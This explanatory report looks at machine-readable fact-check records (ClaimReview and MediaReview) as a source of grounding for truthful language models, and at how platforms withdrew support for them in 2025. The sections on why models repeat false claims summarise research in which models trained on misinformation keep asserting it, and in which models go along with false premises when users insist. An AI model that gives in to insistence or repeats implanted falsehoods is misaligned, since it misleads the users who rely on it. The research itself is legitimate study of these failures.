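# Machine-readable fact-check data as a grounding source for truthful language models

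## What a machine-readable fact check contains and how a language model could use it

A fact check is an article in which a journalist takes a claim that someone has made in public, examines the evidence and publishes a conclusion. Since 2015 many fact-checking organisations have added a block of code to these articles, invisible to readers, that sets out the claim, the person who made it and the conclusion in a fixed form that software can process. The format is ClaimReview, part of schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling the contents of web pages. Search engines were its first big users, and showed the conclusions beside their results (Google dropped that display in 2025). The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism centre at Duke University, collects the records, and its dataset held more than 200,000 fact checks by June 2024, according to Ryan (2024), in *What exactly is the Fact-Check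 Insights dataset?*

These records may have a second use in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model learns from text, some of it false, and sometimes states the falsehoods as fact. The records are a dated, attributed list of claims that professionals have already investigated. Can developers use them to make a model repeat fewer false claims, and what new errors would they introduce?

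### One record, field by field

In this invented example, a Facebook page called Clear Spring Living tells its followers that boiling tap water removes lead. This is false, because the lead stays behind while some of the water boils off. A week later, an outlet called Fact Desk publishes an article on the claim and attaches a record.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| claimReviewed | Boiling tap water removes lead |
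| itemReviewed: author | Clear Spring Living |
| itemReviewed: datePublished | 4 March 2024 |
| author | Fact Desk |
| datePublished | 11 March 2024 |
| reviewRating: ratingValue | 1 (worst 1, best 5) |
| reviewRating: alternateName | False |
| url | link to Fact Desk's article |

The claimReviewed field holds a short summary of the claim. Google's guide for publishers, *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*, recommends fewer than 75 characters so that the text fits on a phone. The field states a false claim without negating it, so a program that copies only this field repeats the false claim.

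The itemReviewed field records who made the claim and when. The outer "author" and "datePublished" fields give the publisher and date of the fact-check article. Because both names also appear inside itemReviewed with different meanings, carelessly written software could attribute the lead claim to Fact Desk.

The reviewRating field contains the verdict, as a number, a text label or both. Google requires the label and treats the number as optional. Ryan describes the number as "not standardized", and the scales do vary. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, gave a 2018 statement by Taylor Swift about the politician Marsha Blackburn an 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, with the label "Mostly True". The sample record in Google's guide, on the claim that the world is flat, uses a scale from 1 to 5. The British organisation Full Fact uses no scale. Its *Basic Usage of Claim Review* shows the numeric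 fields left empty and a sentence summarising the fact check where other publishers put a label such as "False".

The url field links to the full article. Google requires only claimReviewed, reviewRating and url, so a valid record can lack both the claimant and the date of the claim.

The record mostly lacks the fact-checker's reasoning. Data Commons' *Fact Checks*, the documentation of an open-data project that distributes ClaimReview records, states that the release does not include the article's content. A model could use Fact Desk's record to contradict the claim about lead, but not to explain why boiling fails or what a householder should do instead. Some publishers add a sentence or two of explanation in the optional ratingExplanation field. In the Swift record, PolitiFact explains that Blackburn backed a Republican alternative to the bill in question and voted against the final version.

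Full Fact's *Citing Evidence* proposes also listing the main sources in the record, using schema.org's existing citation property. That would help, but a bare list of sources could mislead a machine, because fact-checkers often link to a study to explain that it doesn't show what people say it shows. *Enriching Claim Reviews*, a guest post on schema.org's blog about Full Fact's work, suggests also recording topics, correction requests and shared identifiers.

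### How the format arose

Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and directed the Duke Reporters' Lab, described the origins of ClaimReview in an article for Poynter (2019). In 2015 Glenn Kessler, the Washington Post's fact-checker, suggested that Google highlight fact checks in search results. Google Ideas, a Google unit now called Jigsaw, took up the suggestion, and one of its product managers brought together Adair's lab, a Google researcher and Dan Brickley of schema.org. They designed ClaimReview, but at first publishers had no reason to add the code and platforms had no reason to use it, because each depended on the other going first.

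Their solution was the Share the Facts widget, a visible box that publishers could paste under an article and readers could share. *Discipline and promote*, an academic study of the project, describes it as a badge with a new data standard underneath. Poynter (2016) reported at the launch that FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Washington Post were piloting the widget together. Few readers ever shared it, and some copies appeared in Polish and Japanese for no known reason. The underlying code did catch on, once Google and Bing used it to mark fact checks in their search results.

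In 2018 Google released a web form that lets journalists create records without programming. A programming interface followed, and Shapiro and Baumgartner (2019) announced in *New Source of ClaimReview Markup for Data Commons Feed* that records from both would go into an open feed. Adair's team retired the widget in October 2019. By August 2026 schema.org's page for *claimReviewed* listed the field as used on between 1,000 and 10,000 web domains.

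This history helps explain why the records are short. The designers wanted to label search results, and nobody in 2015 was planning to feed the data to a language model.

### MediaReview, for images and video

A misleading photograph or clip needs a different sort of verdict, because the question is often what someone did to the file, or where and when the footage comes from. Duke Reporters' Lab's *What is MediaReview?* (2020) introduces a related format for such verdicts, which grew out of a classification of manipulated video by two Washington Post journalists, Phoebe Connelly and Nadine Ajaka. Schema.org's *MediaManipulationRatingEnumeration* lists six categories: original, edited or cropped, transformed, staged, satire or parody, and missing context. According to *DecontextualizedContent*, missing context covers unaltered footage presented inaccurately, for instance with the wrong date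 or place.

Duke Reporters' Lab's *MediaReview* (2022) analysed the first 1,156 MediaReview entries, from 43 fact-checking outlets, and found that 56% had the label "Missing Context", although the lab had expected deepfakes. Another 20% had the label "Original", which means only that the footage is authentic. Software could mistake this label for a sign that the claims in a video are true, but many of these entries concerned authentic videos of people saying false things. A ClaimReview record covers the claims themselves, and schema.org provides a property, *associatedClaimReview*, to link the two records. MediaReview is still not widely used. In mid-2026, both this property and the list of categories appeared on fewer than 1,000 domains.

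### Why models repeat false claims

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining on a very large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such text contains many factual errors and that models may reproduce them. *DISCO* (2025) gives an example from TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit common misconceptions. When asked which company makes the objectively best razor a man can get, models often answer "Gillette", probably because the training text contains advertising slogans.

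Kalai and colleagues also analyse a different error, the invented fact. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there only once, they expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn and it guesses. Fact-check records can do little about that, since no journalist will have reviewed a birthday the model has just made up. The records can help with falsehoods that people were already spreading, though later stages of training already remove some of the best-known ones.

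Training text usually contains the correct answer as well as the false one, but that may not be enough for a model to favour the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on a small scale. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one, and measured how much probability the model gave the right solution against every wrong one the error generator could produce. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. With errors that all followed one consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, showing no preference for the truth. One false rule, constructed differently, did receive slightly less probability than the truth, and these are tiny models doing algebra and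 arithmetic, so applying the results to news is speculative. Still, a viral rumour resembles the consistent rule more than random errors, because thousands of posts repeat the same mistake.

Experiments with real misinformation also support this. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on Facebook posts that inflated the number of arson arrests linked to the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The models kept asserting that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer gave the inflated number. A fact check that corrected only the number would not have addressed the claim the models kept making.

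Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which helps only if they find a page with the information they need. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge claims for which PolitiFact had already published fact checks online. OpenAI's GPT-4o with search linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. Two Gemini models from Google almost never linked to anything, and did worse than their counterparts without search. The OpenAI models mostly cited reliable outlets, so they seem to have more trouble finding the right page than avoiding bad ones. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well search better.

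Language models also make errors about events that happen after their training ends, and fact-checkers are late to these events too. In 2019, an edited video spread that made the American politician Nancy Pelosi look drunk. One of Facebook's fact-checking partners took 32 hours to rate it false, and until then there was no verdict for a model to look up. By that time, the video had 2.2 million views.

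Finally, the question itself may contain the falsehood. "How long should I boil tap water to get the lead out?" falsely presupposes that boiling removes lead, and a model trying to be helpful may reply with a number of minutes. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into questions at five levels of insistence, from a neutral query to a demand for an article with citations. The more insistent the question, the more often models agreed with the claim, whether it was true or false. Even models that reason at length before answering left 26–42% of the false presuppositions unchallenged.

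Telling the model to check every assumption isn't a good solution, because most assumptions are true and the model often fails to accept true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found false presuppositions in only about 13 of 100 real chatbot questions. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96 of 100 false assumptions but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. The researchers attribute this to the fact-checking step, which tends to reject whatever it cannot verify. Fact-check records are useful here largely because a matching record gives the model a specific reason to reject one assumption, so the model doesn't have to treat everything the user takes for granted as suspect. The absence of a record is not evidence that an assumption is true or false.

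### Three ways to put a record to use

Grounding means basing a model's answer on outside evidence rather than only on what the model learned in training. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of texts for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt before it answers. For the question about boiling water, the software would add Fact Desk's record, and preferably the article too. DeVerna and colleagues built such a store from 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles. The right summary was among the top three results for 96% of the claims, but the searches used PolitiFact's own wording of each claim, which ordinary users won't do. A model also may not use the retrieved text even when it is relevant. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models may rely more on whether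 a statement occurred in their training text than on the premise they are given.

A developer can instead train the model on the records, for example by turning each one into a question with a correct answer. The model then doesn't have to look anything up when a user asks a question, but if a verdict later changes, the model may keep giving the old one until someone retrains it.

Developers can also use the records without changing what the model knows. They can filter its output by comparing a draft answer with the records before the user sees it, or test the model by asking it about known false claims and counting how often it repeats them. Sathyanathan and colleagues ran such a test with claims that reviewers or reference texts had already settled as true or false. Developers shouldn't test a model on records it trained on, since it may have memorised the answers. Direct questions can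 also miss how a model behaves in other tasks. In another of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, models trained on false documents gave the false answer to direct questions at least 95.8% of the time, but in a card game that depended on the same facts, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

### Precision, recall and macro F1

Researchers who evaluate these systems mostly report the same few scores, including precision and recall. Suppose users ask 100 questions, 20 of which concern a claim that has a fact-check record. A matching program attaches a record to 25 questions and picks the right one for 15 of them. Its precision, the share of its matches that are correct, is 15/25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of the possible matches that it found, is 15/20, or 0.75. A stricter program would usually have higher precision and lower recall.

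F1 combines the two into a single number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the matching program, that comes to 0.67. When a model has to assign verdicts, each label has its own F1, and macro F1 is the average of these, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If 90 of 100 claims are false and 10 are true, a model that always answers "False" is right 90% of the time. Its F1 is 0.95 for "False" and 0 for "True", so its macro F1 is only 0.47.

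DeVerna and colleagues report macro F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on PolitiFact's six-step scale for standard models that answered from memory. A model that always gave the same label and was correct on a fifth of the claims would score about 0.06.

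## How search engines and social platforms used the data and why they cut back

In October 2016 Google began putting a "Fact Check" tag on some Google News articles in a few countries. On 7 April 2017 it extended the tag to Google News everywhere and to search results in all languages. For a fact check in the search results, Google now also showed the claim, who made it and the fact-checker's conclusion, all copied from the publisher's ClaimReview record. Kosslyn and Yu (2017), in *Fact Check now available in Google Search and News around the world*, pointed out that the conclusions were the publishers', not Google's, and that two publishers might contradict each other on the same results page.

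Justin Kosslyn, a product manager at Jigsaw, had started working on the idea at Google News in 2011. He told Poynter (2017) that it became feasible only once there were more fact-checkers and a shared format such as schema.org. A Google spokeswoman said at the time that the tag had been popular with users.

Many pages with the code never got the label. Google first used software to determine whether a publisher was authoritative. Its guide for publishers also required a site to have several tagged pages, and either a corrections policy or a way for readers to report errors. Campaigns, parties and elected officials were excluded. Google didn't guarantee a label even to pages that met every condition, so a missing label didn't mean a missing record.

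Within months, Microsoft introduced a similar label for news articles and web pages on subjects such as health, science and politics, described in its post *Bing adds Fact Check label in SERP to support the ClaimReview markup*. eWeek dates the announcement to 14 September 2017. In March 2019, Shapiro and Baumgartner listed Bing News, Bing Search and Facebook among the users of ClaimReview, alongside Google's services. Google also tried a panel of "Reviewed Claims" about individual news outlets but suspended it in January 2018, according to Poynter's *Google suspends fact checking feature over quality concerns*.

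Until July 2021, Google gave publishers guidance on posting several fact checks on one page. That month it made any page with more than one ClaimReview element ineligible for the fact-check label, under a rule reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Fact Check Guidelines Now Disallows Multiple ClaimReview Per Page* (2021). An outlet that checked ten statements from a televised debate in one article now had to choose one of them, split the article into ten or give up the label. The rule applied only to Google's display, and ClaimReview itself still allowed several records on a page. But most publishers added the code to get the display, so articles published under this rule may well check more claims than their records show.

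### How often people saw the labels

Google seldom published figures on how often it showed fact checks. The best-known figure, from *How we highlight fact checks in Search and Google News* (Mantzarlis, 2019), is that they appeared more than 11 million times a day, in search results worldwide and in Google News in five countries. That is roughly 4 billion appearances a year. The library held a little over 40,000 fact checks at the time, so each appeared about 100,000 times a year on average, although a few popular claims probably accounted for much of the total.

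In a later figure covering only the European Union, Google reported that people saw its fact-check displays 120 million times in the first half of 2024.

Both numbers count how many times a label appeared on a screen, including repeat appearances to the same person and times when someone scrolled past it. Neither measures how many people read the conclusion or believed it. The two numbers also cover different regions and products, so comparing them doesn't show whether the labels were becoming rarer.

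### Meta and the European code, January 2025

The cutbacks started at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta's main fact-checking programme, unlike Google's, paid outside organisations to review posts on its platforms. On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the programme would end in the United States and accused fact-checkers of political bias. Meta replaced it with Community Notes, modelled on X's system, in which users write short notes on posts and rate each other's notes. Writing a note does not require publishing a ClaimReview record, so the new system adds nothing to the supply of records.

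Meta's programme did not formally end in any country outside the United States during 2025, according to the *State of the Fact-Checkers Report*, a survey by the IFCN, the network that accredits fact-checkers. But it supplied an average of only 34.3% of the revenue of the organisations that answered, down from 45.5% the year before.

Google made its own decision about fact checks in the same month, in a dispute with the European Commission. The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation was voluntary, and under its 2022 version companies chose which measures to sign up to. The Commission was about to turn it into a formal Code of Conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) dates the change to 1 July 2025. From then on, independent auditors would check every year whether companies kept their commitments,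 so all the big platforms reviewed what they had signed up to.

In a form signed on 15 January 2025, Google (2025) declined the three commitments on platforms' dealings with fact-checkers, for both Search and YouTube. These were to cooperate with fact-checking organisations, to use their work consistently in its services in every member state and language, and to give them information to help them improve their work. For each, Google said that complying was not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way to reduce the risk of disinformation, and added that Search and YouTube offered users other ways to judge accuracy.

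Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, was blunter in a letter quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2025), which said that building fact checks into the services "simply isn't appropriate or effective". Google was still showing publishers' fact checks in search results that January and continued to for another five months, although the Axios headline that Google "won't add" fact checks could suggest it had none. Google was refusing an audited obligation to show them and to take them into account when ranking pages.

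Other companies besides Google also cut back. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares the commitments that platforms signed in 2022 and 2025. On average, they accepted 6.6 of the 12 fact-checking measures in 2022 and kept 2.4 in 2025. Microsoft dropped all of them for Bing and LinkedIn, arguing that they were disproportionate to the services' risks, although LinkedIn's own risk assessment had rated the risk from election misinformation as high. Facebook and Instagram kept nearly all of theirs but warned that they might reconsider, and TikTok kept some on condition that similar services did the same.

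One of the abandoned measures called for a repository of fact-checking content, which would have been useful to anyone building a truthful model. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped it, as did Meta for Facebook and Instagram, although Meta kept most of the rest of the chapter.

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, an association of fact-checkers, objected in its *Statement on Platforms’ Reduced Commitments to the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) that fact-check labels work and that Community Notes are no substitute. Its members had a stake, since several of the measures concerned their funding and access to the platforms.

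### Google ends the display

On 12 June 2025, Google (2025) announced on its developer blog that it would phase out ClaimReview and six other kinds of structured data in search results: book actions, course information, estimated salaries, learning videos, special announcements and vehicle listings. It said these types were "not commonly used in Search" and that the displays no longer gave users significant extra value. The change would not affect rankings or any use of the data outside Google Search.

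Fact-checkers learned of Google's decision without warning, around the time of their annual conference. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at Full Fact, told Poynter (2025) that its work risked becoming "just another result", especially as Google's AI-written summaries pushed good websites further down the page. Clara Jiménez Cruz of the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita complained in an article for Nieman Lab that Google had ended a ten-year collaboration without consulting the people who supplied the material for free. In *Google kills the fact-checking snippet*, the blogger aramzs (2025) reposted her further objection that Google had not shared the data behind its decision.

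Glenn Kessler and Bill Adair both helped create ClaimReview. Kessler was sorry to see Google drop the display but hoped the tags would be useful to large language models. Adair urged fact-checkers to keep adding the tags, because the records might inform AI search or give fact-checkers new ways to distribute their work.

A Google spokesperson replied that the change was a "minor cleanup" affecting a very small percentage of results, and that it had no effect on traffic to the pages in the company's tests.

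Four billion appearances a year can still be a "very small percentage" because Google handles so many searches. If people made 2 trillion searches a year, a round number used for illustration, 4 billion labels would be one for every 500 searches. The European figure comes to about 660,000 appearances a day, or roughly one for every four EU residents over six months. heise online's *Google does not want to introduce its own fact checks* had already observed in January that fact checks apparently showed up quite rarely. "Not commonly used" may also refer to publishers, and it is plainly right about them, since at most about 10,000 web domains use ClaimReview's central field.

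So the reach figures don't refute Google's statement, but the statement doesn't show that the labels were useless. Most searches are for things like shops, football scores or the weather and involve no disputed claim, so a fact-check label would be rare even if it appeared every time someone needed it. Traffic is also a poor measure, because a reader who saw the word "False" in the search results could learn the verdict without visiting the publisher's site. To find out whether the labels were useful, Google would have to test whether they left people better informed, and it has published no such test.

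Full Fact published some evidence of harm three months later. After a London rally in September 2025, the organiser claimed that the police had estimated the crowd at three million, when their estimate was between 110,000 and 150,000. Google's result for Full Fact's article showed an out-of-context passage from deep in the page, which seemed to connect the march with the Iraq war and put attendance at over a million. *Google Search is vandalising the internet. Here’s how* (2025) reports that in 10–15% of the searches Full Fact then tried, Google displayed a fact check so that it suggested the opposite conclusion.

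Full Fact calls this a small survey and doesn't give the number of searches. It also has no comparable count from before June 2025, so the survey can't show that dropping ClaimReview caused the errors. Dropping it could still have caused them, because without the labelled fields of a ClaimReview record, software that extracts one passage from the page may take the false claim and leave out the refutation. A language model given an isolated passage from a fact check could make the same mistake.

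### Stated reasons and suspected ones

Google has said publicly that it wanted a simpler results page, that the labels were little used and added little value, and, in the European dispute, that it believed fact-checking commitments didn't suit its services. Critics have suggested AI-written answers and American politics as reasons, but Google cited neither in these statements.

Jiménez Cruz accused Google of dropping the display to give priority to AI Overviews, the summaries that its models write at the top of the results. Alexios Mantzarlis, who published the 2019 reach figure while at Google, now writes for Indicator, a publication about online deception. In an article excerpted in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*, he argues more mildly that search based on language models made the change inevitable in some ways, because Google no longer needs publishers to spell out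 the claim and the rating in separate fields. He also found it notable that Google announced no fact-checking feature to replace the display.

Mantzarlis knows the product well, but this is his reading of the situation and he cites no internal decision. What Google has emphasised since then does fit it. When a committee of the British Parliament asked how the company deals with misinformation, Google (2026) replied with its Gemini 3 Pro model's score of 72.1% on a test of factual accuracy, and described its watermarks for AI-generated images and its work on content credentials. The letter doesn't mention fact-check labels. (A model's score on general factual questions is also a weak guide to how often it repeats rumours that are going around.)

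There is less evidence for the political explanation. Two weeks after the announcement, Full Fact wrote in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that it did not know why Google had acted, but pointed to competition in AI and the American administration's hostility to content moderation as pressures on the company. By October, Google had ended its support for the charity, which had received over £1 million from Google or from funds it supports in the previous year. Full Fact (2025) was then more definite, and said it thought a perceived need to please the administration had influenced the decisions of Google and other American technology companies.

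The timing makes this somewhat plausible, since Meta's announcement, Google's withdrawal from the European commitments, the end of the display and the funding cut all fell within ten months. But Walker also wrote in his January 2025 letter that Google had already told the Commission it didn't plan to comply, so the refusal was not a sudden reaction to Meta. Full Fact had also just lost one of its biggest funders when it was writing.

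Google probably didn't end the display itself to save money, since the fact checks cost it nothing, according to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Low use would be enough to explain why Google removed the feature, along with vehicle listings, when it simplified its results page. But low use doesn't explain why Google also gave up its commitments to fact-checkers in Europe, a decision specifically about fact-checking. AI search may have made both decisions easier. The claim about political pressure remains a guess.

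### What still works at the end of 2026

Google removed the fact-check display from its search results but left its fact-check tools online. The table lists the most recent evidence of activity for each service.

| Service | What it provides | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim Search API | Lets software search fact checks by text or image | Documentation online in August 2026 |
| Fact Check Explorer | The same results on a web page, for human readers | Working in May 2026; Google's training page online in October 2026 |
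| Data Commons feed | Records that publishers made with Google's tools | Online in January 2026 |
| Data Commons research dataset | Older records from selected publishers | Online in January 2026 |
| Bing's fact-check label | Marks fact checks in Bing's results | Described in December 2024; present state unclear |

The Claim Search API is the most useful of these for someone building a model, because a program can send it a user's question and get matching records back. According to Google's *Fact Check Tools API*, it returns the same results as Fact Check Explorer and requires a key. Developers can also query it repeatedly to find new fact checks on a subject, and Google documents searches by image as well as by text. But documentation can stay online long after a service has stopped receiving new material, so a developer should check the dates on the records it returns.

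There is a little more evidence that Fact Check Explorer is still available. Mantzarlis reported in June 2025 that Google would keep maintaining it. Outils Tice's *Fact Check Explorer. An excellent fact checking search engine*, a guide last updated in May 2026, describes it as a working product. Google News Initiative's *Google Fact Check Tools* still offered journalists training in October.

Data Commons publishes the feed and the research dataset under a licence that allows reuse with attribution. The feed holds only records made with Google's tools, so it omits publishers that write the code into their own pages, as Full Fact's WordPress plugin allows. Before the phase-out, Google told publishers in a help page that search engines read this feed to recognise fact checks. Google has since removed the label that gave publishers a reason to want that recognition.

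It is less clear whether Bing still shows its fact-check label. The University of Maryland's *A bit more on fact-checking*, a guide for searchers that was online in December 2024, praises Bing for making fact checks very visible. The next month Microsoft dropped its European fact-checking commitments for Bing. This ended an obligation under the code, but Microsoft may have kept the label anyway. Developers don't need the label, since the records are available elsewhere.

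Publishers also lost one of the ways they could find errors in their ClaimReview code, such as a missing verdict, though this got little attention. Search Console, Google's service for website owners, used to report these errors, and a separate test let publishers check a page before it went live. Google removed ClaimReview from both in September 2025 and planned to keep it in Search Console's programming interface only until the end of that year.

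### What the withdrawal changes for model builders

Fact-check records are still available for grounding a model, but newsrooms may produce fewer new ones. Google's results no longer show the label, so newsrooms have less reason to fill in another form after every article.

Some fact-checkers will keep publishing the data anyway. Full Fact was still adding ClaimReview to its articles in September 2025, and Poynter reports that some fact-checkers use the records to guide chatbots and other AI applications. AI companies could create a new incentive by paying for the data, but few have done so. Only 2.9% of the organisations in IFCN's survey had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, down from 5% in 2024, while 62.8% let AI companies' crawlers read their sites. Developers can therefore often collect the articles without paying, which leaves publishers with little to gain from preparing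 a machine-readable version.

Losing Meta's funding may mean that fact checks are never written, whereas losing Google's label makes publishers less likely to tag them. Of the 85 organisations that gave IFCN details of their income from Meta's programme, 37.7% depended on it for more than half their revenue in 2025. The number of active fact-checkers has already fallen from a high of 464 in 2024 to 437 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*).

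These two kinds of loss look alike in a database, because in both cases a publisher's records stop arriving. If the outlet has closed, the developer needs another source for its country or subject. If it is still publishing but has stopped tagging its articles, the developer can extract the claim and the verdict from the text, though this takes more work and produces more mistakes. Counting each publisher's new articles as well as its new records helps the developer tell which has happened.

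Developers also depend heavily on one company. Google runs the Claim Search API and Fact Check Explorer, and its tools produce the records in the Data Commons feed. It gave fact-checkers no notice before ending the display, and it could close the API just as abruptly. Adair advised fact-checkers not to let technology companies be "the only ones who maintain a database" of their work. Developers could likewise keep dated copies of the records they use and draw on the Duke Reporters' Lab's collection as well as Google's.

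## Collecting the records and measuring what they cover

No single download contains every ClaimReview record. Google's Claim Search API and the two Data Commons releases each hold some of them. The Duke Reporters' Lab offers a file called Fact-Check Insights, which contained more than 240,000 claims by June 2024 (Ryan, 2024, *Researchers mine Fact-Check Insights data to explore many facets of misinfo*). Some collections have licences that prohibit use in commercial products.

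Academic groups have built three more collections. ClaimsKG and CimpleKG are knowledge graphs, which are databases that store links between things. They link each claim to the person who made it, the people and places it mentions, and the article that checked it. GESIS, a German social science institute, publishes ClaimsKG, and Burel, Mensio and colleagues describe the other graph in *CimpleKG*. The third collection, FACTors, is a table of English fact checks that Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues collected from publishers' websites (*FACTors*).

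| Source | Size | Languages | Updates | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim Search API | Same records as Fact Check Explorer | Many | Continuous | Key needed; Google's API terms |
| Data Commons research dataset | Five publishers at first release | English | No fixed schedule | Attribution; each record has its own licence |
| Data Commons feed | Records made with Google's tools | Many | Daily | Attribution; each record has its own licence |
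| Fact-Check Insights | Over 240,000 claims (June 2024) | Dozens | Daily | Free, after registration and approval |
| ClaimsKG | 74,066 claims from 13 sites | Mostly English | Latest data from January 2023 | Research only |
| CimpleKG | 203,209 fact checks from 77 publishers (April 2024) | 26 | Daily | Non-commercial |
| FACTors | 118,112 fact checks from 39 publishers | English | Collected in early 2025 | Open download |

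Ryan explains that Duke intends Fact-Check Insights for academics, researchers, journalists and fact-checkers, and generally approves applications within a week. A company's research team might qualify, but it would have to ask. The Data Commons licence allows commercial use but covers only the compilation. According to Data Commons' *Download Fact Check Data*, each record has its own licence, listed in a field called sdLicense, and publishers may set separate terms for their articles. Software that collects the records should therefore keep that field.

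The Claim Search API doesn't offer a full download. Google's reference page for the API, *Method*, says that every request must contain either search text or a publisher's web address, and that the API returns ten results at a time unless the developer asks for more. To build a collection, a developer has to list the publishers and page through their records one site at a time, so the collection will leave out any publisher not on the list. A filter for the age of a record makes nightly updates easy. Burel and colleagues found that the API usually omits the numerical rating and doesn't return the fields that list where a claim appeared.

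### What each source leaves out

Snopes, a large American fact-checking site, puts ClaimReview code in its own pages, and Burel and colleagues' software found 99.98% of the site's 16,321 records there. A developer who relied on the Data Commons feed would probably get few or none of these records, because the feed omits those that publishers code themselves. The research dataset includes Snopes, FactCheck.org, PolitiFact, the Washington Post and the Weekly Standard, but Data Commons' *FAQ* says the dataset is not representative of the ClaimReview data on the web.

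For some other publishers, crawling the website yields no records. Burel and colleagues took lists of fact checks from the Data Commons feed and Google's API, then visited each article to collect the full record. They recovered none from USA Today, the Spanish outlets Maldita and Newtral, or the German news agency dpa, although the lists contained between 3,440 and 4,822 fact checks from each. They suggest that some publishers send their records to Google privately and leave them out of the page. Because the feed lacks Snopes, a developer would need both the lists and a website crawl to cover all of these publishers.

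Burel and colleagues lost 28.93% of the fact checks at this step. Some records had faulty code. Others gave the address of a whole site, such as instagram.com, instead of the specific post, or swapped the links to the claim and the fact check. The team accepted the loss because it preferred accurate records to a larger number. Duke mostly leaves records as the fact-checkers submitted them, so users of Fact-Check Insights have to do some cleaning themselves. A student in Milan who reviewed the file suggested ways the lab could reduce duplicates and fill in missing data.

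Many fact checks have no record. *Towards a Novel Benchmark for Automatic Generation of ClaimReview Markup* (2021) reports that barely half of fact-checkers had adopted the format, and that this made fact checks hard to find, especially in under-represented countries and languages. Later figures suggest a similar share. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analyses 214,646 records from Duke's database, which 236 organisations published between January 2019 and April 2024. Duke counted 451 active fact-checking projects at the end of 2024 (Ryan, *2025 census*, 2025). The 236 organisations equal 52% of that total, although some may have closed by then.

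Even tagged articles can be missing from a collection. Ryan's census found about 40,500 articles with ClaimReview tags in the first five months of 2024 and about 38,000 in the same months of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a month. At that rate, the 22 months from November 2023 to August 2025 would have produced around 170,000, but Guo and colleagues' second download, which covered those months, added only 26,992 records. The gap may exist because the two counts treat duplicates differently or because the download took only part of the database. Developers can check for missing records by comparing their monthly counts with Duke's.

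Researchers can also extract claims and verdicts from articles that have no tags. For FACTors, Altuncu and colleagues used the title and short description in a page's code when the page had neither ClaimReview code nor a clearly marked claim and verdict, and removed 105 stock phrases such as "Fact-check:". They obtained articles from 39 of the 42 organisations that met their criteria. Reuters blocked their software, the Washington Post had a paywall and the connection to Deutsche Welle's server failed. Their public dataset leaves out the full articles for copyright reasons, and ClaimsKG omits them too.

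A direct agreement with a publisher could supply the full text and notice of corrections. Such agreements with AI companies are still rare, but many publishers would not demand one. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 35.8% of organisations allow open distribution of their content, 24.8% require permission or payment, and 30.7% have no formal policy. DeFacto, a European fact-checking project, has published a common news feed format that includes both ClaimReview and MediaReview data, so a developer could read every participating publisher's feed with the same software.

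### Languages, countries, topics and media

Coverage is the share of false claims people encounter or ask about that have a record. A collection of records isn't enough to measure coverage, because it leaves out the false claims nobody checked. But it does show where fact-checkers have focused their effort, and therefore where the records are likely to give a model little help.

In Guo and colleagues' corpus, 31.6% of the records are in English, 13.7% in Arabic, 10.6% in Spanish, 7.5% in Hindi and 6.3% in Portuguese. The corpus has 51 languages, but 15 of them account for 93% of the records. The other 36 average about 400 records each over more than five years. A language's share depends more on its fact-checkers than on its number of speakers. Slovenian, for example, has some 2 million speakers but is among the 15 languages with at least 3,000 records.

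Ryan reports that Duke's June 2026 census found fact-checkers working in about 70 languages, so roughly 20 of these may have no records in the corpus. Altuncu and colleagues mention another research collection, with 264,487 fact checks in 95 languages. That is more languages than the census found, so the two probably count languages differently, or software may have misidentified some languages.

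The same census counted projects in 116 countries, whereas CimpleKG has records from only 36, partly because it accepts only publishers that have signed the IFCN's code of principles. India produced 28.6% of the graph's fact checks, the United States 19.9% and France 15.6%. The French figure is misleading because nearly all of it comes from AFP, an international news agency based in Paris that checks claims in many countries. The five most productive publishers account for 40% of the graph. Africa had 66 or 67 fact-checking projects between 2022 and 2024, but no African country is among CimpleKG's top ten countries.

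Guo and colleagues used a language model to sort their corpus by topic. Politics and government made up nearly 30% of the claims, health and medicine 17.3% (about 37,000 records), and international relations and conflicts 12.6%. Political claims were most frequent near big elections, and health claims jumped during the COVID-19 pandemic. A developer building a medical chatbot should therefore check how many of the health records concern anything other than COVID-19.

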